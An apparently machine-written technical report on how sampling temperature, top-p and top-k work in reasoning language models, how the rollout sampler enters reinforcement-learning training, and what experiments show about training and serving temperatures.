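# Reasoning models trained and served at developer-fixed sampling settings

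## How a reasoning model's next word is drawn, and who sets the rules

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. Like any language model, a reasoning model produces text one small piece at a time. For each piece, the model computes a probability for every piece that could come next, and then a separate procedure, the sampler, picks one.

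For years, anyone who built a product on a language model freely chose the sampler's settings, the best known of which is temperature. But developers of reasoning models often recommend particular values, and some hosted services reject requests to change the settings. Reasoning models also learn differently from earlier models, because much of their training material is text sampled from the models themselves. So it is no longer obvious whether the sampler is part of the trained system or still a separate control.

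### From scores to a word

The pieces are tokens, each a word or part of a word. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, a guide for customers, gives about four characters as the size of a token, so that 100 tokens come to roughly 60 to 80 words. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically tens of thousands of them, and at each step it computes a raw score for every one. These scores are the logits, and they can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called the softmax converts them into probabilities:

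pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to 1. At T = 1 the logits are unchanged. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between them, which favours the likely tokens, while one above 1 narrows the gaps and makes the probabilities more even. The name comes from statistical physics, where the Boltzmann distribution gives the probability that a system occupies a particular energy state, according to the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*.

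Suppose a model had only three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5 the logits double to 4, 2 and 0 before the exponential, and A's share rises to 0.87. (The rows below may miss 1 by a hundredth because of rounding.)

| Temperature | A | B | C | Top-p = 0.9 discards | A and B afterwards |
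|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | C | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.03 | C | 0.84 and 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | C | 0.88 and 0.12 |

Temperature changes the odds between tokens but never their order. A is 2.7 times as likely as B at T = 1 and 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5. The difference may not matter much in a single draw, but a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers. If every step looked like this one, 1,000 tokens would include about 90 Cs at T = 1 and about 16 at T = 0.5. Each C would become part of the text from which the model computes its next logits.

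The last two columns of the table show top-p, also called nucleus sampling. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p, sets the other probabilities to zero, and rescales the remaining ones to sum to 1. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, A alone has a probability of 0.67, but A and B together reach 0.91, so top-p removes C. It also removes only C at T = 0.6 and T = 0.5, where A alone is still below 0.9. Without top-p, C would be drawn 9% of the time at T = 1 and under 2% of the time at T = 0.5.

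Top-p and temperature interact, sometimes abruptly. If the software applies temperature first, as in the table, then somewhere below T = 0.44 token A passes 0.9 by itself and top-p removes every alternative. At T = 2, A and B together reach only 0.81, so all three tokens stay. In its reference for customers, OpenAI recommends altering temperature or top-p but not both, which seems sensible because their combined effect is hard to predict.

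Top-k is a cruder rule that keeps the k most likely tokens whatever their probabilities, so k = 2 would discard C at every temperature. Holtzman and colleagues objected that no single k suits every step. When dozens of continuations are reasonable, a small k discards good ones. A large k causes trouble when one token has nearly all the probability, because it keeps unsuitable tokens and the rescaling then makes them more likely.

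Greedy decoding means always taking the most likely token. Softmax sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature approaches 0, but the temperature cannot be exactly 0 because the formula divides by it. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), software that accepts "temperature = 0" usually handles it as a special case by switching to greedy or near-greedy decoding. Google Cloud warns that even then, responses to the same prompt can vary slightly.

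Services offer a few other controls over the draw. A frequency penalty makes a token less likely the more often it has already appeared, and a presence penalty makes it less likely once it has appeared at all. OpenAI's logit bias adds a chosen number to the logits of chosen tokens before sampling, and a value of −100 effectively bans a token. A seed fixes the source of randomness, but both companies promise only a best effort to return the same output for the same seed.

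Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. It is the sum of each probability times its logarithm, with the sign reversed. With natural logarithms, the three-token example has an entropy of 0.83 at T = 1 and 0.44 at T = 0.5. The entropy would be 1.10 if the three tokens were equally likely and 0 if one were certain.

### How temperature became the operator's setting

These techniques were first used in text generation to fix the output of models that had already been trained. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) used neural networks to write stories, drawing each word from the 10 most likely candidates and tuning a temperature for each network at generation time. Completely random sampling tended to introduce very unlikely words. Beam search, which looks for the sequence with the highest overall probability, tended to produce common phrases and repetition.

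Holtzman and colleagues found the same two failures in GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Given the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes, beam search ended up repeating the name of a Mexican university, while unrestricted sampling produced incoherent quotations. They blamed the second failure on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable but together too likely to be drawn. They proposed top-p to cut off this tail and offered it for use "with arbitrary models". That was natural at the time, because no sampler took part in GPT-2's training. The model learned by predicting the next token of existing web pages, and each prediction was compared with the token that actually came next.

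OpenAI released the smaller GPT-2 for people to run themselves. Its instructions, which survive in a copy of the *gpt-2* code repository, list temperature and top-k among the "flags for controlling the samples", with 0.7 and 40 as the example values. A year later, OpenAI (2020) launched an API that let other companies' software send text to a model on OpenAI's computers and get text back. Temperature was one of the fields in the request. Twilio's tutorial *Getting Started with OpenAI's GPT-3 in Node.js* sets it to 0.7 in a request for song lyrics in the style of Megadeth.

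OpenAI's current reference still lists temperature as an optional number between 0 and 2. OpenAI advises customers who want repeatable results to set it to 0 and keep their other settings the same in both places, on its help page *Why am I getting different completions on Playground vs. the API?* This advice makes sense only if customers can choose the settings.

Hosting also separated the people involved into parties with different powers. The developer trains the model, the operator builds a service on it, and the user talks to that service. "Operator" and "user" are the terms in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), where operators are the companies and individuals who reach the model through the API, typically to build products. One person can be both operator and user, as when a programmer builds an app and is its only user. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public statement of how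 its models should behave, uses "developer" for a customer of its API, which this report calls an operator.

Reasoning models also gave operators an effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's reference lists seven values, from "none" to "max", though not every model supports them all. This setting is separate from how the sampler draws each token.

### A sampler inside the training

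DeepSeek described how it made such a model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers started with an ordinary language model and gave it a simple template, with a place for reasoning followed by a place for the answer. They trained the first version, R1-Zero, without human-written worked solutions. During training, its average score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer.

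The method is reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check. The trainer takes a question, such as a mathematics problem with a known result, and samples a group of complete responses, called rollouts, from the model. A program scores the rollouts, in the simplest case with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and an update to the model then raises the probability of the rollouts that scored well and lowers the probability of those that did not (*ReSyn*, 2026). DeepSeek used 32 questions per training step, with 16 rollouts for each, and graded each rollout by subtracting the average score for that question's group and dividing by the group's standard deviation. With plain right-or-wrong scoring, if 4 of the 16 are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The updated model then generates new rollouts, and the cycle repeats. R1-Zero went through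 10,400 such steps. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, where an action is the choice of a token.

This loop cannot run without a sampler. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, point out that the rollouts are the data that update the policy, so a change in how the system generates them can change what the model learns. Under strictly greedy decoding, all 16 responses to a question would be identical and receive the same score. Each score would then equal the average, so every grade would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Let It Calm*, note that a high temperature adds variety but risks producing nonsense, which gives the checker little to reward.

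Somebody therefore has to pick a setting before training starts. DeepSeek sampled R1-Zero's rollouts at a temperature of 1. ROLL, a software framework for this kind of training, uses a temperature of 0.95, a top-p of 0.7 and a top-k of 50, according to the survey in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026). If a setting changes the model's own probabilities, the rollouts come from a slightly different policy than the one the update adjusts, unless the training calculation accounts for the setting.

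### Part of the system, or a control on it

The University of New Mexico's course teaches that temperature does not change a model's knowledge, only how the model samples from it. This seems to conflict with *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), which holds that reinforcement learning on sampled text makes the decoding strategy a core component of learning, so the choice no longer matters only when the finished model runs.

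The course and Zhou and colleagues can both be right. The course's point is that the weights are fixed once training ends, and temperature doesn't change the logits for a given stretch of text. Zhou and colleagues are discussing how training shaped those weights. A model trained with one sampler might run perfectly well with another, or it might work properly only near the setting used in training. We can't tell which from the softmax formula.

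The question is whether training produces a model and a sampler that belong together, or only a model, which an operator may pair with whatever sampler suits the job. This is easily confused with a second question, which is who has authority over the sampling setting. Even if the model and sampler belong together, a developer could publish the right setting and let operators change it. A developer might also fix the setting for reasons unrelated to training.

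Several kinds of evidence bear on this. The mathematics of reinforcement learning can show whether temperature enters the quantity that training improves. Experiments that train the same model at different temperatures can measure how much the choice matters in practice, though many of them use models far smaller than the commercial ones. Developers' documents record the settings they trained with and the settings they recommend, and it matters whether the two agree. A recommendation alone does not prove that departing from it does harm. The direct evidence on harm comes from tests that measure how accuracy and behaviour change when finished models run at other settings. The record of hosted services is mostly evidence about who sets the rules. It shows which requests companies reject, what reasons they give, and what operators can no longer do.

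## What temperature does inside reinforcement learning

A reasoning model is rewarded for text sampled at a particular temperature, so the training objective depends on that temperature. A simple change to the model's weights can be mathematically equivalent to a change in temperature.

### The objective contains the temperature

Let h be the question plus whatever the model has written so far. If the sampler runs at temperature T and discards no tokens, it draws token a next with probability π_T(a | h), the entry for a in softmax(z / T), where z is the list of logits. The distribution π_T is the tempered policy. The probability of a whole response y to a question x, written π_T(y | x), is the product of these probabilities over all the tokens in y. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) defines the tempered policy the same way and notes that it equals the model's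 own distribution only at T = 1.

Training tries to raise the average score of the responses. If R(x, y) is the score of response y, the average for one question is

J_T = Σ_y π_T(y | x) R(x, y)

and the full objective averages J_T over the training questions. A given response has the same score whatever the weights are, so the weights affect J_T only through the probabilities. The slope of a positive function equals the function times the slope of its logarithm, which gives the policy gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises J_T fastest:

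∇J_T = Σ_y π_T(y | x) R(x, y) ∇log π_T(y | x)

The right-hand side is an average over responses drawn from π_T. Rollouts are drawn from π_T, so the trainer can estimate the gradient from a handful of them without listing every possible response. In practice it first subtracts the group's average score from R, as DeepSeek did. Using the result, called the advantage, in place of R makes the estimate less noisy without changing its direction on average.

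The logarithm of a product is a sum, so each token contributes its own term. If the sampler drew token a, the slope of log π_T(a | h) with respect to the logit of a is (1 − π_T(a | h)) / T, and with respect to the logit of any other token b it is −π_T(b | h) / T. Suppose tokens A, B and C have logits 2, 1 and 0, and the sampler drew B in a response with an advantage of +1. At T = 1 the update pushes the logits by −0.67, +0.76 and −0.09, times the learning rate. At T = 0.5 it pushes them by −1.73, +1.77 and −0.03. The lower temperature makes the overall push larger, but the push on C, which the sampler now hardly ever draws, is only about a third of what it was at T = 1.

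J_T depends only on how the model performs at T. Suppose C is a blunder that ruins any response containing it, and every step looks like the example. A 20-token response avoids C 15% of the time at T = 1 and 73% of the time at T = 0.5. Training would reduce the probability of C much less at T = 0.5 than at T = 1, because C is already rarely sampled at the lower temperature. The raw logits could therefore keep a tail of bad tokens that would appear more often if the model were later sampled at a higher temperature.

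### The same change, made in the weights

A language model computes its logits in its last layer. The layers below turn the text so far into a list of numbers, v, and the last layer multiplies v by a matrix W that has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so z = Wv. Dividing both sides by T gives

z / T = (W / T) v

Suppose a second model is identical to the first except that its last matrix is W / T. (If the last layer also adds a constant to each logit, the constants are divided by T too.) On any text, the second model's logits are the first model's logits divided by T. At temperature 1, it therefore gives every next token the same probability that the first model gives it at temperature T. Since responses are generated one token at a time, the probabilities of whole responses match too. Changing the temperature from 1 to T therefore has the same effect on the output as dividing the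 last layer's weights by T.

*A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* reports an experiment that started training from a less certain version of a 2-billion-parameter model, made by dividing its logits by 1.2. At temperature 1, the altered model behaved as the original had at 1.2, and its average entropy rose from 0.30 to 0.40. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning at temperature 1 with no tokens discarded, changes to the weights had brought the entropy back to 0.30.

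An operator who lowers T from 1 to 0.6 gets the same behaviour as if they had multiplied the model's last matrix by 1.67. Few people would call a model with that altered matrix the one the developer trained and tested. This makes it hard to separate the model from its temperature by treating the weights as the model and the temperature as a setting applied to its output.

But the edit is very small. It has one degree of freedom in a model with billions of weights, never changes which token is most likely at a given step, and leaves everything below the last layer unchanged. The developer's number also looks rather arbitrary, because a developer that trained at 0.6 could divide the last matrix by 0.6 and publish the result with a recommended temperature of 1. A temperature has meaning only relative to the scale of the logits it divides, so we can't tell from the algebra alone whether the sampler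 is part of the system.

The effect of a serving temperature should depend on its ratio to the training temperature. If two developers train models to the same tempered policy, one at T = 0.6 and the other at T = 1, the first model's raw logits must be 0.6 times as spread out as the second's. Serving the first model at T = 1 is then equivalent to serving the second at about T = 1.67. Real runs will follow this only roughly, because they start from the same pretrained weights and stop long before they reach any ideal policy.

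The twin models also learn slightly differently, even though they behave identically. Under plain gradient descent, every layer below the last receives the same update in both models, but each update to the last layer moves the tempered logits 1/T² times as far in the model with the dial, which is 2.8 times as far at T = 0.6. Temperature therefore also acts a little like a learning rate for the last layer, so an experiment that varies only the rollout temperature also changes that layer's effective learning rate.

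### Top-p and top-k have no equivalent in the weights

The softmax gives every token a probability above zero if the logits are finite. Top-p and top-k set some probabilities to exactly zero, which rescaling the last layer cannot do.

Top-p removes C from the example without changing the odds between A and B, whereas temperature can make C rare only by changing those odds too. *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes top-k as working like top-p in this respect, since changing k changes which tokens are allowed but not the odds between the allowed ones.

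Another set of weights could approximate a truncated policy by giving the discarded tokens very low logits. But this would require many changes throughout the network, because which tokens are discarded depends on the preceding text. Temperature is therefore the only sampler setting the equivalence covers.

### Tempering tokens and tempering responses

The sampler applies temperature to each token separately, so a low temperature can favour responses that are unlikely as a whole.

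Suppose the first token of a response is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Ten equally likely endings can follow A, but only one can follow B. Each full response that starts with A then has a probability of 0.06, and the one that starts with B has a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding picks A because it is the more likely first token, so it produces a response nearly seven times less likely than the one that starts with B.

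A different procedure would temper whole responses. It would raise the probability of each complete response to the power 1/T and then rescale so that the total is 1. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, and the two procedures move in opposite directions:

| Procedure | Starts with A | Starts with B |
|---|---|---|
| No tempering | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Tempering each token, T = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Tempering whole responses, T = 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

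*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that token-level and response-level tempering differ, and calls the belief that they are the same "a common misconception". Token-level tempering adds up the probabilities of all the endings after A, then squares the sum. Response-level tempering squares each ending's probability, then adds the results, which gives A less weight because its 0.6 is split among ten endings. The difference also appears in the rescaling because, as *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out, the ordinary sampler rescales after every token by a factor that depends on the text so far, whereas response-level tempering rescales only once.

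*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) traces the gap to how concentrated the probability is among the possible endings. In the example, token-level tempering makes the odds of A against B 2.25 to 1. The sum of the squared probabilities of the endings is 0.1 after A and 1 after B. Multiplying 2.25 by 0.1 gives odds of 0.225 to 1, as in the last row of the table. This correction depends on text that has not been generated yet, so no fixed scaling of the current logits can supply it. According to *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), the two procedures agree only on the final token, because no text follows it.

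Reinforcement learning improves the token-level policy. Training at a low temperature rewards the answers that tend to result when the sampler favours the likeliest token at each step, rather than the model's likeliest complete answers.

Karan and Du also built a sampler that approximates the response-level version. It repeatedly rewrites a response from a random point onwards and keeps or rejects each rewrite based on how likely the two versions are. On models that had not been trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning, the sampler nearly matched the results of that training on a set of mathematics problems and beat them on a set of programming tasks, but it used much more computation per answer. This is decent evidence that a sampler can produce some of the gains people usually credit to training, although theirs does far more than change the temperature.

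### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

The policy gradient above assumes that the trainer computes its probabilities at the temperature the sampler used. This isn't automatic, because current systems generate rollouts with one program, the inference engine, and compute gradients with another, the training engine (*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). If the inference engine divides the logits by 0.6 and the training engine doesn't divide them, the rollouts are off-policy, meaning they were drawn from a policy other than the one the update adjusts.

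Mismatched temperatures do harm even when the rewards carry no information. Suppose every rollout gets an advantage of +1. If the temperatures match, the pushes on the logits cancel on average, because the sampler draws each token with the same probability the trainer's formula uses. If the sampler runs at 0.6 and the trainer at 1, the sampler draws A 82% of the time, while the trainer gives it a probability of 67%. The average push is then +0.15 for A, −0.09 for B and −0.06 for C, so A becomes more likely although the rewards don't favour it. With an advantage of −1, every sign flips and A becomes less likely.

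In group-based training, these pushes often don't cancel even though the advantages within a group add up to zero, because many trainers weight every token equally and long responses contain more tokens. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* shows that long responses fail more often, so the negative advantages apply to more tokens and the net push is negative. A negative net push raises the entropy when the sampler is sharper than the trainer's policy.

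The standard correction is to weight each draw by the importance ratio, which is the trainer's probability for the token divided by the sampler's. Averages over the sampler's draws then match averages over the trainer's policy. In the example, the ratio is 0.81 for A, which the sampler draws too often, and 1.59 for B and 3.09 for C, which it draws too rarely.

The ratio for a whole response is the product of its token ratios, which soon becomes unmanageable. If 100 tokens all looked like the example, a typical response at T = 0.6 would contain 82 As, 15 Bs and 3 Cs, and its combined ratio would be about 0.0015. A response with the mix typical of T = 1 (67 As, 24 Bs and 9 Cs) would have a ratio of about 1,800. The average ratio over all possible responses is exactly 1, but nearly every response the sampler produces has a weight close to zero, and a very rare one counts more than a million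 times as much as a typical one. An estimate from 16 rollouts would therefore be almost entirely noise. Smaller disagreements also compound, so a ratio of 1.01 on every token becomes 2.7 after 100 tokens and about 21,000 after 1,000.

Trainers therefore accept some bias to reduce noise. Many apply the ratio to each token separately. That corrects the distribution of the next token, but *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* notes that it doesn't correct the distribution of the preceding text. Others cap the ratio. Yang and colleagues, who start each rollout at a temperature of 1.2 and lower it as the response goes on, found that the worst of 16 responses improved steadily only when they capped the ratio.

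For temperature, a much simpler fix is to divide the trainer's logits by T as well. Zhou and colleagues' method picks a new temperature at each step, stores it with the rollout, and reuses it in the update. The sign-law experiments tested the fix directly, with rollouts sampled at temperature 0.7 and no tokens discarded. When the trainer used temperature 1, two ways of handling responses that hit the length limit led to different entropy. Dividing the trainer's logits by 0.7 left only 2% of that difference.

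So the policy that improves depends on what the trainer does with the temperature:

| What the trainer computes, for rollouts at T | Policy whose average score it improves |
|---|---|
| Probabilities at T | The model at T |
| Probabilities at 1, with exact ratios for whole responses | The model at 1 |
| Probabilities at 1, with no ratios | Neither exactly, because a pull towards or away from the sampler is mixed in |

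In the second row, temperature is only a way of gathering varied data, so there is no reason to treat T as the model's proper setting. If a developer states only the temperature at which it drew rollouts, an outsider can't tell which policy the trainer was improving, because that also depends on how the trainer used the rollouts.

The developers themselves can get this wrong. By default, vLLM, a widely used inference engine, reports the probabilities from before temperature, top-p and top-k are applied. A trainer that puts these in the bottom half of the ratio compares the model with itself, so the ratio is about 1 and corrects nothing. *vLLM V0 to V1* (2026) describes a team that ran into this default when it moved its training system to a new version of the engine. Its trainer needed the probabilities that the sampler had used. Changing one option removed the average error in the ratios,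 but the training curves still differed from those of the old system. They matched only after the team also changed the engine's caching and scheduling defaults, changed how it loaded new weights, and had it compute the last layer at higher numerical precision.

The sampler and the trainer can give the same token different probabilities even when every sampling setting matches, because they round numbers differently. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) treats this mismatch as a separate source of bias that the usual limits on update size don't address. The developers of the multimodal model *LongCat-Next* (2026) found that training often collapsed after a severe mismatch on a handful of tokens, or even one. The sampler might give a token a probability above 0.4 while the trainer gave it 0.01. Importance ratios delayed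 the collapse by a few steps, and the developers eventually filtered out the affected data. Unstable training is therefore weak evidence by itself that the temperature was wrong.

### How trainers handle discarded tokens

Truncation creates a mismatch that importance ratios cannot correct. In the example at T = 1, top-p at 0.9 keeps A and B, which together hold 0.91 of the probability. The sampler scales both up so that they sum to 1, which makes the ratio 0.91 for each. Weighting the update by 0.91 only makes it slightly smaller, because the sampler never draws C and no weight on A or B can make up for that. A tempered sampler doesn't have this problem, because it still draws every token occasionally.

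The sign-law researchers measured the consequences with a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95, both common values. Exact token-level ratios left 98% of the unwanted effect on entropy in place. In longer runs of the 2-billion-parameter model, with unfinished responses counted as failures, accuracy on unseen problems fell from 45.8% to 28.1% by step 25 and to zero by step 50. As the probabilities spread out, the sampler discarded more of them, which widened the mismatch and caused further damage. When the trainer applied the sampler's restriction to its own probabilities, accuracy was 69.2% after 100 steps.

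A 9-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern over ten steps. Its accuracy fell from 78.7% to 75.3% without a correction and rose to 84.2% with one. Before these ten steps, the model had already been trained for 20 steps without a correction, so part of the rise may be recovery from earlier damage.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) uses such a correction, called Keep Sampling Mask. DeepSeek truncates sampling during training because the sampler would otherwise occasionally draw extremely unlikely tokens, and the update would treat them as something to learn from. But truncation gives the sampler a smaller set of possible actions than the policy in the update has, which breaks the assumption behind the importance ratio. So the system records which tokens top-p or top-k removed at each step of the older model's rollout, and removes the same tokens from the current model's choices during the update.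 DeepSeek reports that using top-p with this step kept the model's language consistent during training.

In the formula from *Stale but Stable* (2026), the trainer sets the logit of every discarded token to minus infinity before applying the softmax, so those tokens get a probability of zero and the others share the total. In the example, the trainer computes 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B, the same probabilities the sampler used. The mask stays fixed while the model changes, even if top-p would keep a different set of tokens for the updated model.

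DeepSeek's model activates only some of its internal sub-networks, called experts, for each token. The sampling and training programs can pick different experts for the same text, so the trainer also reuses the experts that were active when the sampler drew the token.

The idea of training on a restricted vocabulary is older than reasoning models. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) proposed limiting the policy to a top-p set taken from a periodically refreshed copy of the model. The survey in the sign-law paper found 55 training frameworks, technical reports and recipes that disclose their training sampler, and 7 of them train with an uncorrected mismatch. ROLL, for example, doesn't divide the trainer's logits by its sampling temperature. A team can also avoid the problem by sampling from the full vocabulary, as in the experiments in *Stale but Stable*,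 which ran at a temperature of 1 with top-p and top-k switched off.

The choice between a mask and no truncation affects what the model learns about unlikely tokens. If the sampler draws B in a successful response, an update without a mask or truncation lowers the logit of C by 0.09 times the learning rate. With the mask, the update has no direct effect on C's logit, which changes only as a side effect of changes elsewhere in the network. A model trained with the mask has been rewarded only for text drawn from the shortened lists. An operator who switches top-p off lets the sampler draw tokens that were not sampled at those points in any rollout, with probabilities left over from earlier training.

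## Training experiments that vary the sampling temperature

The mathematics doesn't show how much the rollout temperature matters, so researchers train copies of one model at different temperatures and compare the results.

These experiments usually report average accuracy, which is the share of single attempts that are right, and pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Pass@k therefore rewards a model for having a variety of approaches. Yang and colleagues point out that a question the model gets right only 7% of the time already has a pass@64 of 99%.

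### Too cold and too hot

In group-based training, a model learns from a question only when some rollouts succeed and others fail. If the model answers a question correctly with probability q and the trainer samples eight rollouts, the chance of a mixed group is 1 − q⁸ − (1 − q)⁸, which is 99% at q = 0.5 but only 15% at q = 0.02 or q = 0.98.

As the temperature falls, the rollouts become more alike. On each question, q moves towards 1 if the model's most likely line of reasoning works and towards 0 if it doesn't, so fewer groups are mixed and the model learns from fewer questions. Updates also raise the probability of tokens from successful rollouts, which tends to lower the entropy and make the next rollouts even more alike.

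The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares training at sampling temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0, with everything else the same, including 16 rollouts per question. At 0.6, entropy either started extremely low or fell to nearly zero within about 100 steps, and learning slowed and then stalled. Entropy eventually shrank at 1.0 too, but the model learned much more in the early stages and had more room left to improve.

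Raising the temperature helps at first, because the model tries approaches it would otherwise skip. But it can also make each token more likely to ruin the response. If that chance rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 per token, the share of 3,000-token responses without such a token drops from 74% to 5%. Then q, the chance of a correct response, falls towards 0 on every question, and few groups contain both correct and incorrect responses.

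In *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR*, Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for the highest usable training temperature. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open Alibaba model, on about 7,500 mathematics problems at a range of fixed temperatures. Training converged satisfactorily only at temperatures below about 1.4.

### How much a fixed temperature matters

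Between these extremes, the differences are fairly small. Zhou and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models at three fixed temperatures. Each run took roughly 235 steps, or four passes through the same kind of mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per question. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks and pass@8 over three of them, in percent.

| Rollout temperature | 1.7B model, accuracy | 1.7B model, pass@8 | 4B model, accuracy | 4B model, pass@8 |
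|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.2 | 49.9 | 22.4 | 59.6 |
| 0.6 | 27.7 | 57.7 | 37.6 | 68.0 |
| 1.0 | 28.9 | 56.1 | 38.5 | 68.4 |
| 1.2 | 29.4 | 59.6 | 39.6 | 68.2 |

Training at any of these temperatures added at least 14 points of accuracy. The gap between the best and worst temperatures was 1.6 points for the smaller model and 2.0 for the larger, roughly a tenth of the gain from training. The best temperature also varied across benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues tested each model with the temperature strategy it was trained with, so the table does not separate the effect of training temperature from that of test temperature.

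Dang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*, instead tested every model at temperature 1.0. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason, and trained it for 200 steps. Accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 39.1% to 42.0% after training with rollouts at 0.9, 41.6% at 1.2 and 42.6% at 1.5. Pass@8 rose from 57.8% to 60.8%, 61.1% and 62.1%, respectively. The accuracy differences are too small to rank the temperatures, because two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 questions, and one more correct answer on each would add 1.2 points to the average.

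Still, training at 1.5 clearly worked here, although Zhuang and colleagues had problems above 1.4 with a model of about the same size. A plausible explanation is that the two models started with different entropies. A model that already puts most of its probability on one token at each step can be trained at a higher temperature.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), from NVIDIA, compared temperatures of 0.6, 0.85 and 1.0 in the second stage of reinforcement learning on mathematics. Training at 0.85 gave the best scores on all four reported tests and training at 0.6 gave the worst, with a gap of up to 4.4 points between them. At 0.6 the entropy began at about 0.15, and the model explored too little. At 1.0 it explored more at first but earned lower rewards, which the developers think pushed it back towards safe choices. As a rule of thumb, they recommend choosing a temperature that keeps the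 entropy of the temperature-adjusted probabilities near 0.3.

Since models differ in the scale of their logits, a developer can't simply copy another developer's number.

All of this evidence comes from short runs that trained small open models mostly on mathematics. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, about 50 times as long as Dang and colleagues trained their models. Zhuang and colleagues warn that a temperature that looks good early in training can cause a collapse later, and that temperatures with the same early results can diverge widely as training continues. A difference of one or two points after 200 steps may therefore be weak evidence about a commercial model.

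### Training at one temperature and testing at several

Experiments that vary both the training and test temperatures bear most directly on whether an operator should serve a model at its training temperature. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on rollouts sampled at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and tested each resulting model at several temperatures. The best test temperature was higher for models trained at higher temperatures.

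The policy gradient predicts this pattern, since training at a low temperature can leave a tail of bad tokens that the model would sample more often at a higher temperature. The result is the best available evidence that training ties a model to a sampler setting. But it comes from one very small model, and the best sampling temperature can closely track the training temperature even if nearby temperatures perform almost as well.

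*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) varied the training method rather than the training temperature. It compared models trained by reinforcement learning with models trained to be more certain of their own predictions, using four sets of mathematics problems and repeating the experiment with 16 random seeds. Higher test temperatures often improved the reinforcement-learning models but steadily reduced the accuracy of the models trained for certainty, which did very well with greedy decoding. An operator therefore can't choose one temperature for mathematics that is best for every model.

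Zhuang and colleagues argue instead that, once training is over, temperature only reshapes the token probabilities. Accordingly, they measured average accuracy at a test temperature of 0.2 for small models they had trained at 1.0 or above.

The two positions are compatible, because the best test temperature could rise with the training temperature and still stay well below it. A developer that trained at 1.0 could then sensibly recommend 0.6, and an operator would be wrong to assume that the two temperatures should match.

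The *SimpleRL-Zoo* result also complicates the other comparisons. If every model is tested at the same temperature, some will be closer to their best setting than others, so part of any difference between them may come from the test temperature rather than from what they learned.

### Changing the temperature within a response

A fixed temperature applies equally to the choice of a proof strategy and the next digit of a sum. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) calls temperature the most basic form of exploration but says it doesn't systematically encourage deep or structural exploration. Several groups have therefore tried to put the randomness where it is most useful.

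Yang and colleagues put it at the beginning. They had a reasoning model branch into several continuations at different points in its responses, and took a majority vote over the answers. Early branches gave better results than late ones. Their training method accordingly starts each response hot and cools it as the response grows. After a few opening tokens at a temperature of 1, the temperature of token t is

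τₜ = max(1 + τ_max − exp(t / d), τ_min)

where τ_max is the starting temperature, τ_min is the floor, and d sets how slowly the response cools. The default start is 1.2, with a floor of 0.1 for the smaller models. The value of d begins at 25 and grows by 5 with each training step, because responses tend to get longer during training.

With these values, the temperature falls surprisingly fast early in training. At the start of training it reaches 0.1 after about 19 tokens, so sampling is close to greedy for nearly all of the response. By step 100 it takes about 390 tokens to fall that far.

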